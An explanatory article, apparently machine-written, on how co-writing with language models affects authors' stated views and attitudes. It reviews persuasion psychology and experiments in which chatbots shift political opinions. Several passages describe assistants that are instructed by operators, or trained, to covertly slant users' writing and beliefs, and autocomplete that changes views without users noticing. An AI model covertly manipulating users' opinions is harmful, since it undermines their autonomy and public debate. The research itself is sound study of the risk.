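# Co-writing with language models and its influence on authors' opinions

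## How people write with language models and what opinion influence means

Co-writing with a language model means writing a text partly with words that a computer program generates. The author may type nearly everything and accept a phrase now and then, or type a few notes and get back a finished piece. The practice spread with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users above one billion. Much of what these people write is email and job applications, but some of it is opinion, such as comments, essays, letters to a newspaper and posts about a local vote. With opinion texts, it matters whether the generated words change what the author says, and whether the author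 later comes to believe it.

### How a language model continues or rewrites a text

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next in a text. It picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point. Suppose someone writing a post about a proposal to make their town's buses free has typed "Free buses would". A model might give "help" a probability of 30 percent, "reduce" 12 percent and "cost" 4 percent (the numbers are invented). Because the choice is partly random, a writing tool can run the model three times and offer three different continuations, though most of them will still praise the proposal.

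The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, so arguments common in that text become likely in the output. They then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which shifts its wording toward what the raters liked.

The company behind a writing tool usually places its own instructions ahead of the user's text, and the user normally never sees them. The company may instruct the model to use a friendly tone, or to argue against free buses. The model computes its probabilities from all the text it is given, so that one instruction might raise the probability of "cost" from 4 percent to 40. Training can also make an assistant favour one side of a question, and the two causes look the same to the author. In either case, the assistant is called an *opinionated assistant*.

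Rewriting works the same way. Typically the tool gives the model the finished text plus a request such as "fix the grammar", and the model generates a new text from the first word onward. A sentence comes back unchanged because copying it was the most probable continuation, and nothing locks it in place. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that America was perhaps not ready. The researchers had Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, correct only the grammar. Its version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This shows that a model asked for light editing can still change the meaning, but the researchers picked the case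 as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

### Four forms of help

The resident with the bus post opposes the proposal. Her bus comes once an hour, and she would rather pay a fare for one that comes every fifteen minutes. She could get help in four ways.

With an *automatic inline suggestion*, she types "Free buses would" and stops to think. After a moment, the grey text "help families who struggle with rising costs" appears at the cursor. She didn't ask for this suggestion, but she has read it whether she accepts it with a keystroke or types over it.

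With an *invoked continuation*, similar text appears in the same place, but only after she presses a key or button. She has had the chance to think first and has chosen to ask for a suggestion. Some tools then show a short list to choose from.

For a *full draft from notes*, she opens a chatbot and types "post against free buses, mine comes once an hour, spend the money on more buses", and the chatbot returns a 150-word post. She chose the conclusion and one reason, and the model supplied the order of the points, the concessions to the other side, and any reasons she hadn't listed.

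In *rewriting*, an author might give the model three sentences that she has written herself and wants to make clearer. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical tool, built for its experiments on cover letters, that shows the author's text in a left-hand panel and the revised version on the right.

| Form of help | Who starts it | Usual length | Where it appears | Options offered |
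|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic inline suggestion | The program, after a pause in typing | A few words to a sentence | At the cursor | Usually one |
| Invoked continuation | The author, with a key or button | A sentence to a paragraph | At the cursor or in a menu beside it | One to several |
| Full draft from notes | The author, with a written request | The whole text | In a chat window or side panel | Usually one, more on request |
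| Rewriting of a finished text | The author, with a written request or a button | About the length of the original | Beside the original or in its place | Usually one |

These are conventions of current products, and a designer could make automatic suggestions a paragraph long or limit invoked ones to five words. An experiment that compares an autocomplete tool with a chatbot changes all four columns at once, so any difference in influence could come from any of them.

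In practice, authors also mix these forms. Participants in a study by Abdulhai and colleagues could use a chatbot however they liked while writing a short essay. They used it to find ideas, expand text they had already written, finish an essay after writing the first paragraph themselves, review a complete essay, and write the whole thing. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, shows a similar range. Some students kept almost none of the generated text, and 26 kept none at all. Others pasted generated passages into the editor and revised them there. Still others wrote their own drafts and then replaced them with ChatGPT's text, which makes it hard to say who wrote the essay, even with a full record of the session.

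### How common this is, and how much of it is editing

Roughly half of US adults now use AI for writing at least occasionally. In YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, 51 percent said they never do, down from 60 percent in August 2025, while the share who do so at least weekly rose from 12 to 17 percent. Fuqua and Townsend (2026), in *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, report similar results from a January 2026 survey, in which 44 percent of adults had used AI to revise something they had written and 40 percent to write a paragraph or more, with 15 percent doing each at least weekly. These figures depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026), from April, only 24 percent had ever used AI to "draft or proofread written content".

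Whether people use chatbots mostly to edit or mostly to generate text depends on what counts as editing. Chatterji and colleagues classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages and found that writing made up 40 percent of work-related messages in June 2025. About two thirds of all writing messages asked for changes to a text the user supplied. The common claim that people use chatbots mainly as editors is based on this two-thirds figure, which includes translation. Requests to edit or critique a text made up 10.6 percent of all messages, and writing as a whole made up 28.1 percent, so editing in the ordinary sense accounts for less than two fifths of writing messages.

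Full drafts look more common when we count people instead of requests. In a story-writing experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 100 participants with access to an AI tool sent 357 requests, of which 38 percent were for editing and 30 percent for full stories, but 91 percent of the participants asked for at least one complete draft. Someone who asks for a draft and then has it shortened three times adds one drafting request and three editing requests to the tally, even though the model wrote the text being edited. People reported less use of full drafts when YouGov asked Americans who write with AI what they use it for, in August 2025. Revising particular sentences was named by 48 percent, writing parts of a document by 35 percent, writing whole documents that they then edit by 18 percent, and writing documents that they send unedited by 8 percent.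 A paid task with a chatbot available surely encourages full drafts more than everyday life does, so the share of people who use them for ordinary opinion posts is probably somewhere between 18 and 91 percent.

Newer usage data suggest that writing remains one of the main uses. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and classed 21.5 percent as writing. The volunteers were paid online workers, so the figure does not represent their countries as a whole. Anthropic (2026) found that about a third of conversations with its chatbot Claude produced a written deliverable such as a document or a presentation. Delegation varied by tool in the same report. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session that produced one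 in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, contained a single human prompt. Some of this output is made public. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reports signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing on one in ten sampled webpages.

None of these figures separates opinion texts from CVs and work email. They also provide little information about automatic suggestions, the only form of help that writers don't request and the hardest to count. Chatbot logs don't contain these suggestions, and survey respondents may not think of grey text in an email program as "using AI".

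### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"The AI influenced her opinion" can mean at least four things, and a study that measures one may provide no evidence about the others.

Her *stated view* is the opinion her text expresses, as readers or trained raters judge it. Suppose she writes her three sentences against free buses and asks for a clearer version. The new version ends by calling for further study of a promising idea, and she posts it because she is in a hurry. Her stated view has moved to the middle, but she would still tell a pollster the next morning that she opposes free buses.

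Her *attitude* is what she would tell that pollster, and it can change even if her text doesn't. She might reject a dozen suggestions about families who can't afford the fare and publish exactly the post she had planned, then find a week later that she minds the proposal less. Someone analysing her post would not detect the change. It could also happen without anyone arguing with her. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues use the term *latent persuasion* for influence that arises because a model makes some views easier to express than others.

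Her *choice of topics* can change even if her position and conviction stay the same. The assistant keeps suggesting text about the tax bill, she accepts some of it, and her finished post opposes free buses because of their cost without mentioning that her own bus comes once an hour. This hardly matters for one post, but if a thousand residents write with the same assistant, the council may hear a great deal about taxes and almost nothing about the timetable.

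The *impression on readers* is what they conclude about the writer, such as how sure, educated or friendly she is, and whether she wrote the text at all. A rewrite could change this impression without changing her claims or beliefs. For example, if "my bus comes once an hour" becomes "service frequency remains inadequate", her neighbours might picture a consultant as the writer.

The four often occur together, and none is harmful in itself. An author who changes her mind because a suggestion contains a good argument is responding as readers ordinarily do. There is more reason to worry when she would object to the change if someone pointed it out, or when one assistant pushes very many authors the same way.

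### How experiments isolate the effect of an assistant

People who write with AI differ from people who don't in age, education and other ways, so comparing the two groups' opinions shows little about the assistant's influence. Experimenters therefore use a *control group*, which does the same task without the thing being tested, and *random assignment*, which places participants in groups by chance. With enough participants, the groups then start out alike on average.

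Lira and colleagues tested how practising with AI affects writing skill. They randomly assigned 2,238 people to practise on a cover letter with an AI rewriting tool, to practise without it, or not to practise at all. Everyone then wrote a new letter unaided. The group that had practised with AI wrote better letters than the group that had practised alone, with an *effect size d* of 0.38. An effect size d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.38 puts the average member of the higher group above about 65 percent of the lower one. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The practical difference can still be small. When raters chose between pairs of letters, those from the AI group won 54 percent of the time and those from the group that practised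 alone won 50 percent.

Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 55 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness with a chatbot available, and 45 to write without one. Participants in the first group decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, and 12 declined to have it generate any of their essay. The paper's best-known result, that extensive use raised the number of neutral essays by nearly 70 percent, concerns people who chose to use the chatbot heavily, so random assignment does not rule out differences that existed beforehand. The chatbot may have made their essays neutral, or people with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the most willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any effect by including participants who barely used the chatbot.

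*Demand effects* are a separate difficulty, which arises when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and let that guess affect their answers. Someone who has just spent ten minutes writing with an assistant that kept praising free buses can easily work out the purpose of a survey question about them. She may give the answer she thinks the researchers want, or resist it. A control group without an assistant doesn't solve this, because its members have seen nothing to make them suspicious. Researchers can disguise the topic, bury the key question among unrelated ones, ask it again weeks later, or ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Attitude measures are especially vulnerable because participants can change a survey answer without consequence.

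## Psychological theories of how writing an opinion can change it

Long before language models existed, psychologists had people argue for positions they opposed and found that many then shifted their beliefs toward those positions. Several theories try to explain this. An important difference between them for co-writing is whether an author must put suggested words into her own text for her opinion to change, or only has to see them.

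### Cognitive dissonance

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called *cognitive dissonance*, when two of their thoughts conflict. If the resident who opposes free buses tells a public meeting that they are a good idea, she can't easily take the statement back, but she can relieve the discomfort by deciding that she likes the proposal.

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) proposes that the amount of dissonance depends on the ratio D/(D + C), where D is everything that conflicts with the statement and C is everything that justifies having made it, such as a threat or a payment. A larger payment increases C and so reduces the dissonance. People paid a lot to say something they don't believe should therefore change their minds less than people paid a little.

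To test this, they had male Stanford students spend half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, and another half hour giving square pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then said that an assistant hadn't turned up, and offered the student either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, actually an undergraduate working for the researchers, that the tasks were fun. A control group skipped this step. Afterwards an interviewer, who didn't know which group a student was in, asked how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5. The control group averaged −0.45, the $20 group −0.05 and the $1 group +1.35. If the amount paid made no difference, a gap this large between the two paid groups would arise by chance about three times in a hundred.

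But each group had only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith also left out 11 others, most of whom had been suspicious, refused the money or told the woman the truth. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, so the students who remained in that group may have been the more easily influenced ones.

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay against their own view and reminded some of them that they were free to decline. A student who knows she can refuse has no excuse for what she writes, so on this theory she should feel more dissonance and change her mind more. This design, called *induced compliance*, became the standard test of the theory.

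### Self-perception

In the 1960s Daryl Bem argued instead that people often work out their opinions from what they have done, much as an observer would. In his account, a student paid $1 to praise a dull task concludes that he must have liked it a little, whereas a student paid $20 can attribute his praise to the money. Bem described the experiment to people who hadn't taken part and asked them to guess a participant's rating. They guessed that a student paid $1 had enjoyed the tasks more than a student paid $20, which matched the real result. The observers had no discomfort to relieve, so Bem argued that the original students needn't have had any either. His test showed that inference could produce the result, but not that the original students had formed their opinions this way.

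### Role-playing and biased scanning

In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue aloud for forecasts, for example about how many cinemas would still be open in three years. According to *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), participants who argued for a forecast were more likely to adopt it than a passive control group, and they were also more confident. Another comparison from Janis and King's work, which continued in a second study in 1956, is especially relevant to generated text. As Festinger and Carlsmith describe it, people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who heard one or who read out a prepared speech while concentrating on their delivery.

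The usual explanation is *biased scanning*. Someone who has to make a case searches her memory for reasons on one side, and those reasons are still on her mind when a researcher asks for her opinion. If the resident had to argue for free buses, she might remember a neighbour who walks home from the clinic to save the fare. She already knew about him but hadn't connected him with the proposal. This is a form of *self-persuasion*, in which people change their attitudes by producing or elaborating arguments themselves.

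Festinger and Carlsmith checked whether biased scanning could explain their result. They secretly recorded the students' conversations with the woman, and two raters judged how strongly and convincingly each student had praised the tasks. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every rating, so arguing harder doesn't explain why the $1 students changed their opinions more. But the students chatted for only two minutes and worked from a list of phrases such as "I had a lot of fun", so they had far less need to find reasons than someone writing an essay does.

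### Information, expertise and defaults

An author can also change her mind because a suggestion tells her something new. Janis and King's experiments isolate this route fairly well in the participants who only listened, since they received the arguments without having to make them. Strandberg and colleagues cite a similar comparison from 1967, in which groups that discussed an issue changed their attitudes more than groups that listened to a recording of another group's discussion. Both comparisons suggest that taking part has an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves, but they don't imply that listening has no effect.

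People may also defer to a source they consider expert. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but attributed them to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The trustworthy source changed more opinions at first, but the difference had largely disappeared a month later. People can defer to software too. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people sometimes accept an algorithm's advice when it is clearly wrong, and that algorithms have more influence when decisions are difficult. Researchers call over-reliance on machine output *automation bias*.

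A *default* is the option that applies if a person does nothing, and people tend to keep it. When Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people in 2003 about becoming organ donors, roughly twice as many agreed when they had to opt out as when they had to opt in. Jakesch and colleagues present latent persuasion as an extension of this finding to language. But a convenient default explains only a change in the author's stated view. If her attitude also changes, one of the other routes must be involved.

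### What a large replication found

The essay experiments provided weak evidence. A typical one (Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, 1983) had 30 participants in three groups and found an effect of d = 2.40, which is implausibly large for this kind of study. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) repeated it in modified form with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries.

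At nearly all the laboratories, the unwelcome position was that the students' own university should raise tuition fees. Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour. The experimenter simply told one group to begin. The experimenter told a second group that taking part was completely up to them, and they signed a form. A third group was also free to decline, but wrote about other policies the university should look into.

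Writing the essay changed attitudes, and freedom of choice made no difference. On a nine-point scale, students who freely argued for higher fees became 1.00 point more favourable than they had been at least a week earlier, compared with 0.47 for those who wrote about other policies (d = 0.31). Students who had been told to argue for higher fees moved by 0.97, almost the same amount. A missed reminder doesn't explain this similarity, because students who were reminded that they could decline rated their freedom to do so at 6.50 out of nine, against 4.44 for the others.

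The essays softened the students' opposition without reversing it. Students who freely argued for higher fees rated the idea at 2.60 on average, on a scale where 1 meant strong disagreement and 5 was the midpoint.

Critics replied that a rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so the low-choice group may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that attitudes moved toward the essay only among writers who reported high freedom of choice. But those feelings of freedom were not randomly assigned. Students with strong views may both feel less free when writing against them and be harder to move, as Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Replication Fails*. They also found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer,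 but researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory.

Their survey of 104 older studies found a median of 13.5 participants per condition, whereas detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology (d = 0.43) with reasonable reliability takes about 86. The evidence that people must feel free to refuse before an essay changes their minds is therefore weak, but there is now strong evidence that writing the essay itself has a modest effect.

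Why the essay has this effect is less clear. Vaidis and colleagues asked students how they had felt while writing. Those who freely argued for higher fees reported more conflict than those who wrote about other policies (2.61 against 1.89 on a five-point scale) and somewhat more discomfort. The researchers treat this as evidence against self-perception theory, which does not involve discomfort. But in the group that freely argued for higher fees, students who felt more conflicted ended up less favourable to the increase, and discomfort did not statistically account for the essay's effect. The strongest opponents may have felt worst and changed their opinions least, but the result gives dissonance theory little support.

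Self-persuasion fits the main results well, since it requires neither choice nor discomfort. But the experiment can't confirm it, because no group read someone else's arguments for higher fees. Some of the change could have come from thinking about the university's budget for the first time, and reading a good leaflet might have had the same effect.

### Choice blindness

An author who accepts a language model's suggestion presents words she didn't write as her own. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have studied a more extreme case, in which people defend answers they never gave. *Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has switched the result of one's choice. The researchers first demonstrated it with photographs of faces, then with opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each participant's answers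 on a survey of moral views. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

The same laboratory then tried this during Sweden's 2010 election campaign, asking voters about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). While each participant filled in the form, the experimenter wrote out a false set of answers favouring the other side, then stuck it over the real one. This changed an average of 6.8 answers. Participants corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92 percent accepted a total score that placed them in the opposite camp. On a 100 mm line between the coalitions, their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm toward the false score,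 compared with 1.7 mm in a control group.

Hall and colleagues conclude that 48 percent of these voters were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes about 18 percent who were undecided at the start. A better measure of the effect is the 29 percent who began with a clear preference and finished either undecided or on the other side. The result may depend on the country or the election. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

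The researchers in the Swedish election study explained the trick at the end of it, so they couldn't test whether the new views would last. Strandberg and colleagues waited a week before telling anyone. In two experiments with a total of 372 people, participants rated policy statements on a tablet, and the software moved two of the answers to the opposite side of the scale. A random half of the participants only read out and acknowledged the answers shown to them, while the others also explained why they held those views.

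Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. A few minutes later, they rated the statements again. People who had only acknowledged an altered answer had moved toward it by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, and people who had explained it had moved by about 30. A week later, the shifts were still about 10 points and 20 points, respectively. Attitudes barely changed where participants had corrected the altered answer.

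The extra effect of explaining is less certain than these averages suggest, because they cover only the altered answers that participants accepted. Participants who had to give reasons corrected about 55 percent of the altered answers, compared with 45 percent for the others. When the analysis also includes the corrected answers, giving reasons makes no statistically clear difference in either experiment. Explaining a view may help some people notice that it isn't theirs and persuade others to adopt it.

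Choice blindness resembles self-perception. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), which reports similar experiments in the United States, suggests that participants look at their own survey answers and infer the reasons behind them. In co-writing, however, an author who sees grey text appear knows that she didn't write it, so these experiments probably overstate the effect of a suggestion she has just accepted. They may be a better guide to the effect of rereading her post a month later, when she no longer remembers which sentences she wrote.

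### What each theory predicts for co-writing

The theories lead to different expectations about an assistant that favours one side. The table gives the most natural reading of each theory, though its supporters could dispute some entries.

| Route to a changed attitude | Must the author accept the text? | Should knowing about the bias reduce the shift? | Is reading enough? | Should longer generated text matter? |
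|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Yes | Probably, because she can blame the tool | No | Little, since one clear statement is enough |
| Self-perception | Yes | Yes, because the text reveals less about her | No | Somewhat, if she regards it as her own |
| Biased scanning | No | Only if she then looks for opposing reasons | Only weakly | Only if it leads her to think of more reasons |
| New information | No | Partly, because she may doubt the facts | Yes | Yes, if it adds new arguments |
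| Deference to an expert | No | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Default | Yes, and another route must then change her attitude | Only if she makes the effort to replace the text | No | Yes, because it saves more typing |

The entry on dissonance and bias is the most doubtful. An author who knows that the assistant is biased has an excuse for what it wrote, much like the student paid $20. But if she accepts a sentence after a warning, the decision is more clearly her own. The replication suggests that freedom of choice matters less than dissonance researchers believed, so the warning might have little effect either way.

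Some critics of the replication also said that its essays were too long and that shorter ones produce more dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the studies behind this claim were far too small to establish it.

Several routes could operate at once, which makes them hard to separate. In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) reports that attitudes shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, that a plain list of the same arguments had less effect, and that warnings didn't help. Of the six routes, biased scanning fits these findings best, but the researchers didn't design the experiments to identify the mechanism.

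### Why it matters who composes the text

Suppose the resident asks a chatbot for a balanced post and, in a hurry, publishes a draft that mostly praises free buses. She hasn't searched for any of the reasons in it, so she is more like the people who read out a prepared speech than those who improvised. She also knows that the chatbot wrote the draft, which makes it poor evidence of her own opinion. Its general points about household budgets may persuade her less than the memory of her neighbour walking home from the clinic would have. According to the theories that depend on her own part in the writing, a full draft could change her stated view a lot but her attitude only a little, though it could still change her attitude by telling her something new.

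Editing a suggestion may bring self-persuasion back. If the assistant suggests "help families who struggle with rising costs" and the writer adds that her neighbour skips appointments because of the fare, she has supplied the most convincing part of the argument herself. Advait Bhat and colleagues use the term *reactive writing* for composing by judging and elaborating on suggestions. The assistant may also make a reason easier to think of by giving her the start of one. Vaidis and colleagues cite research showing that people persuade themselves more readily when arguments come easily to them.

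The choice blindness experiments offer some support for this, because people who explained an answer they had wrongly accepted shifted more than people who only acknowledged it. The length of the explanation seemed to matter less. Strandberg and colleagues recorded explanations lasting from 36 seconds to more than four minutes, but among accepted answers, participants who talked for longer didn't shift noticeably more. If co-writing works the same way, a five-word suggestion that the author completes with her own reason could change her attitude more than a page she pastes in unread, though completing it also gives her a chance to notice that she disagrees.

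## Experiments in which people read AI-written arguments

The tuition experiment did not show whether reading a good leaflet would have changed students' minds as much as writing the essay did. Similarly, if the resident objects less to free buses after an hour of writing with a slanted assistant, she may have been influenced only by reading its arguments, and her own writing may have had no effect. To find out, researchers need to know how much attitudes change when people only read generated arguments.

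### A single message

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. In the first, participants rated their support for banning smoking in public places, read one message and rated their support again. Some read one of 50 messages of about 190 words that GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, had generated from a short request. Others read one of 50 messages written by members of the public competing for a $100 prize for the most persuasive text. A control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

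On a scale from 0 to 100, the generated messages raised support by 3.6 points compared with the control text, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. In the second experiment, on an assault weapons ban, the shifts were 1.8 and 2.4 points respectively. Neither experiment showed a clear difference between the two kinds of message. In the third experiment, generated messages on four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, shifted readers' support by 3.2 points on average.

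Deference to a machine can't explain these shifts. In Bai and colleagues' second experiment, 94 percent of participants who read a generated message said a human had probably written it. They may still have deferred to a supposed expert, since readers rated the writers of generated messages as better informed, more logical and less angry. In an exploratory analysis, the generated messages had more effect on people who already leaned toward the policy, so they might affect opponents less than the averages suggest.

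Messages from later models have had larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), some of the British participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, two OpenAI models. These messages moved readers by 6.1 and 6.9 points. The participants and issues differed from those in the American experiments, which may explain part of the increase. Larger models probably won't raise these figures much. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 720 messages from 24 models and found that each increase in size added less persuasiveness than the last.

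A shift of six or seven points is about the same size as the tuition essay's effect, which was half a point on a nine-point scale, or between 6 and 7 percent of the range. The comparison is loose because the students began strongly opposed and wrote about their own fees, but it gives no reason to assume that writing an argument persuades people much more than reading a good one.

### A conversation with a chatbot

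The 200-word messages were a small part of a larger project. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position, discussed it in writing with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. They could leave after two turns (a turn is one message from each side) but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

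On average across versions of the experiment, participants moved 9.4 points more than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions reached 15.9 points. People who initially disagreed moved further, by 15.2 points on average, the reverse of what Bai and colleagues found for single messages. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading its 200-word message, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

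Not all studies have found that conversation is more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The British experiments were far larger, so they could detect a difference that a smaller study would miss, but their conversations also contained much more text than their messages.

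In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for one side in an election could also shift people's opinions of the candidates. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary by the think tank AEI. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that roughly a third of the initial change remained weeks later.

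AEI describes the American effect as about four times that of an average political advertisement, but the figure for advertisements came from earlier experiments with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried to avoid this weakness in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In the first, chatbots raised the share of participants who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, whereas a real campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. These figures measure changes in the share of supporters, so they can't be compared with average shifts on a 100-point scale. The comparison between chatbots and the advertisement was also uneven, because the advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the median chatbot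 wrote 614 words.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far. It compared models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Participants didn't know whether they were writing to a person or a model. The debaters shifted participants' views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by about 14.

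### Words, claims and turns

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 almost instantly. If this difference explains the models' advantage, a writing assistant that offers only a few words should have much less influence.

The 2025 British experiments suggested that information was important to how the models persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling, moral appeals and careful listening were all less persuasive than facts. The researchers also had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

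But nobody randomised the number of claims. Instructions to use facts can alter the tone and length of a reply as well as its content. With only eight sets of instructions, the estimated correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was also very imprecise (0.77, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.99). When Lin and colleagues barred their chatbots from using facts and evidence, the chatbots lost more than half of their effect, according to PsyPost. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally.

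In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some models to replies of about the same length and speed as the debaters'. They compared these models with unrestricted ones and with 43 of the debaters, who had by then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Wait for a reply | Turns | Checkable claims per conversation | Shift in attitude |
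|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | About 5 | 9.7 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | About 12 | 9.7 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | About 37 | 13.8 points |

Restricting the models reduced their effect by 4.2 points, which erased their lead over the debaters. This is the best evidence that longer generated text persuades more. Still, the effect fell by less than a third, even though the replies lost about four fifths of their words. One reason may be that the short replies were denser, with roughly one claim for every 30 words instead of one for every 50. Another is that each additional claim probably adds less than the one before. At the rate found in 2025, losing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points rather than 4.2.

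The researchers delayed the restricted models' replies as well as shortening them, so the delay may explain part of the result. Participants may have used the 92 seconds to think of objections, or they may have lost interest. An experiment that changed only the length would be more useful for judging writing tools, which can show a short suggestion instantly.

Even without the delay, length and information would be hard to separate. Suppose a chatbot gives the resident a 60-word case for free buses and her neighbour a 240-word one. The longer text has room for the results of a trial in another town, the cost per household and a figure for missed clinic appointments. If the neighbour changes his mind more, one of those facts may have convinced him, the number of facts may have impressed him, or he may have spent longer thinking about buses. Padding the short version to 240 words without adding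 facts would make it tedious, and squeezing all the facts into 60 words would make the text hard to follow.

Statistical analyses suggest, though not decisively, that the number of claims matters more than the number of words. When Hackenburg and colleagues included both counts in one analysis of the 2026 conversations, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average effect. Yet the coached debaters did as well as the restricted models with fewer than half as many claims, so something besides the count must have helped them. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that word count partly accounted for their models' advantage when they analysed it alone, but not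 once they included other language features.

Chen and colleagues' results fit the information account less well. The researchers used the same fact-focused instructions as the 2025 British experiments and found no overall benefit. The instructions made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 to 11 percentage points. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged a concrete action, such as signing a petition, were considerably more persuasive. The finding about claims may still hold, because a rating for sources and numbers is not a count of claims, and newer models may supply plenty of facts without being told to. But the results suggest that removing statistics is not enough to make a model harmless.

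The content of a conversation seems to affect persuasion more than the number of turns does. People talked with restricted and unrestricted models for almost equally long, but the unrestricted models persuaded them more. A correlation between longer conversations and greater persuasion would not by itself show that length persuades, because participants decided when to stop, and someone who finds the arguments interesting is likely to stay.

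### More claims, less accuracy

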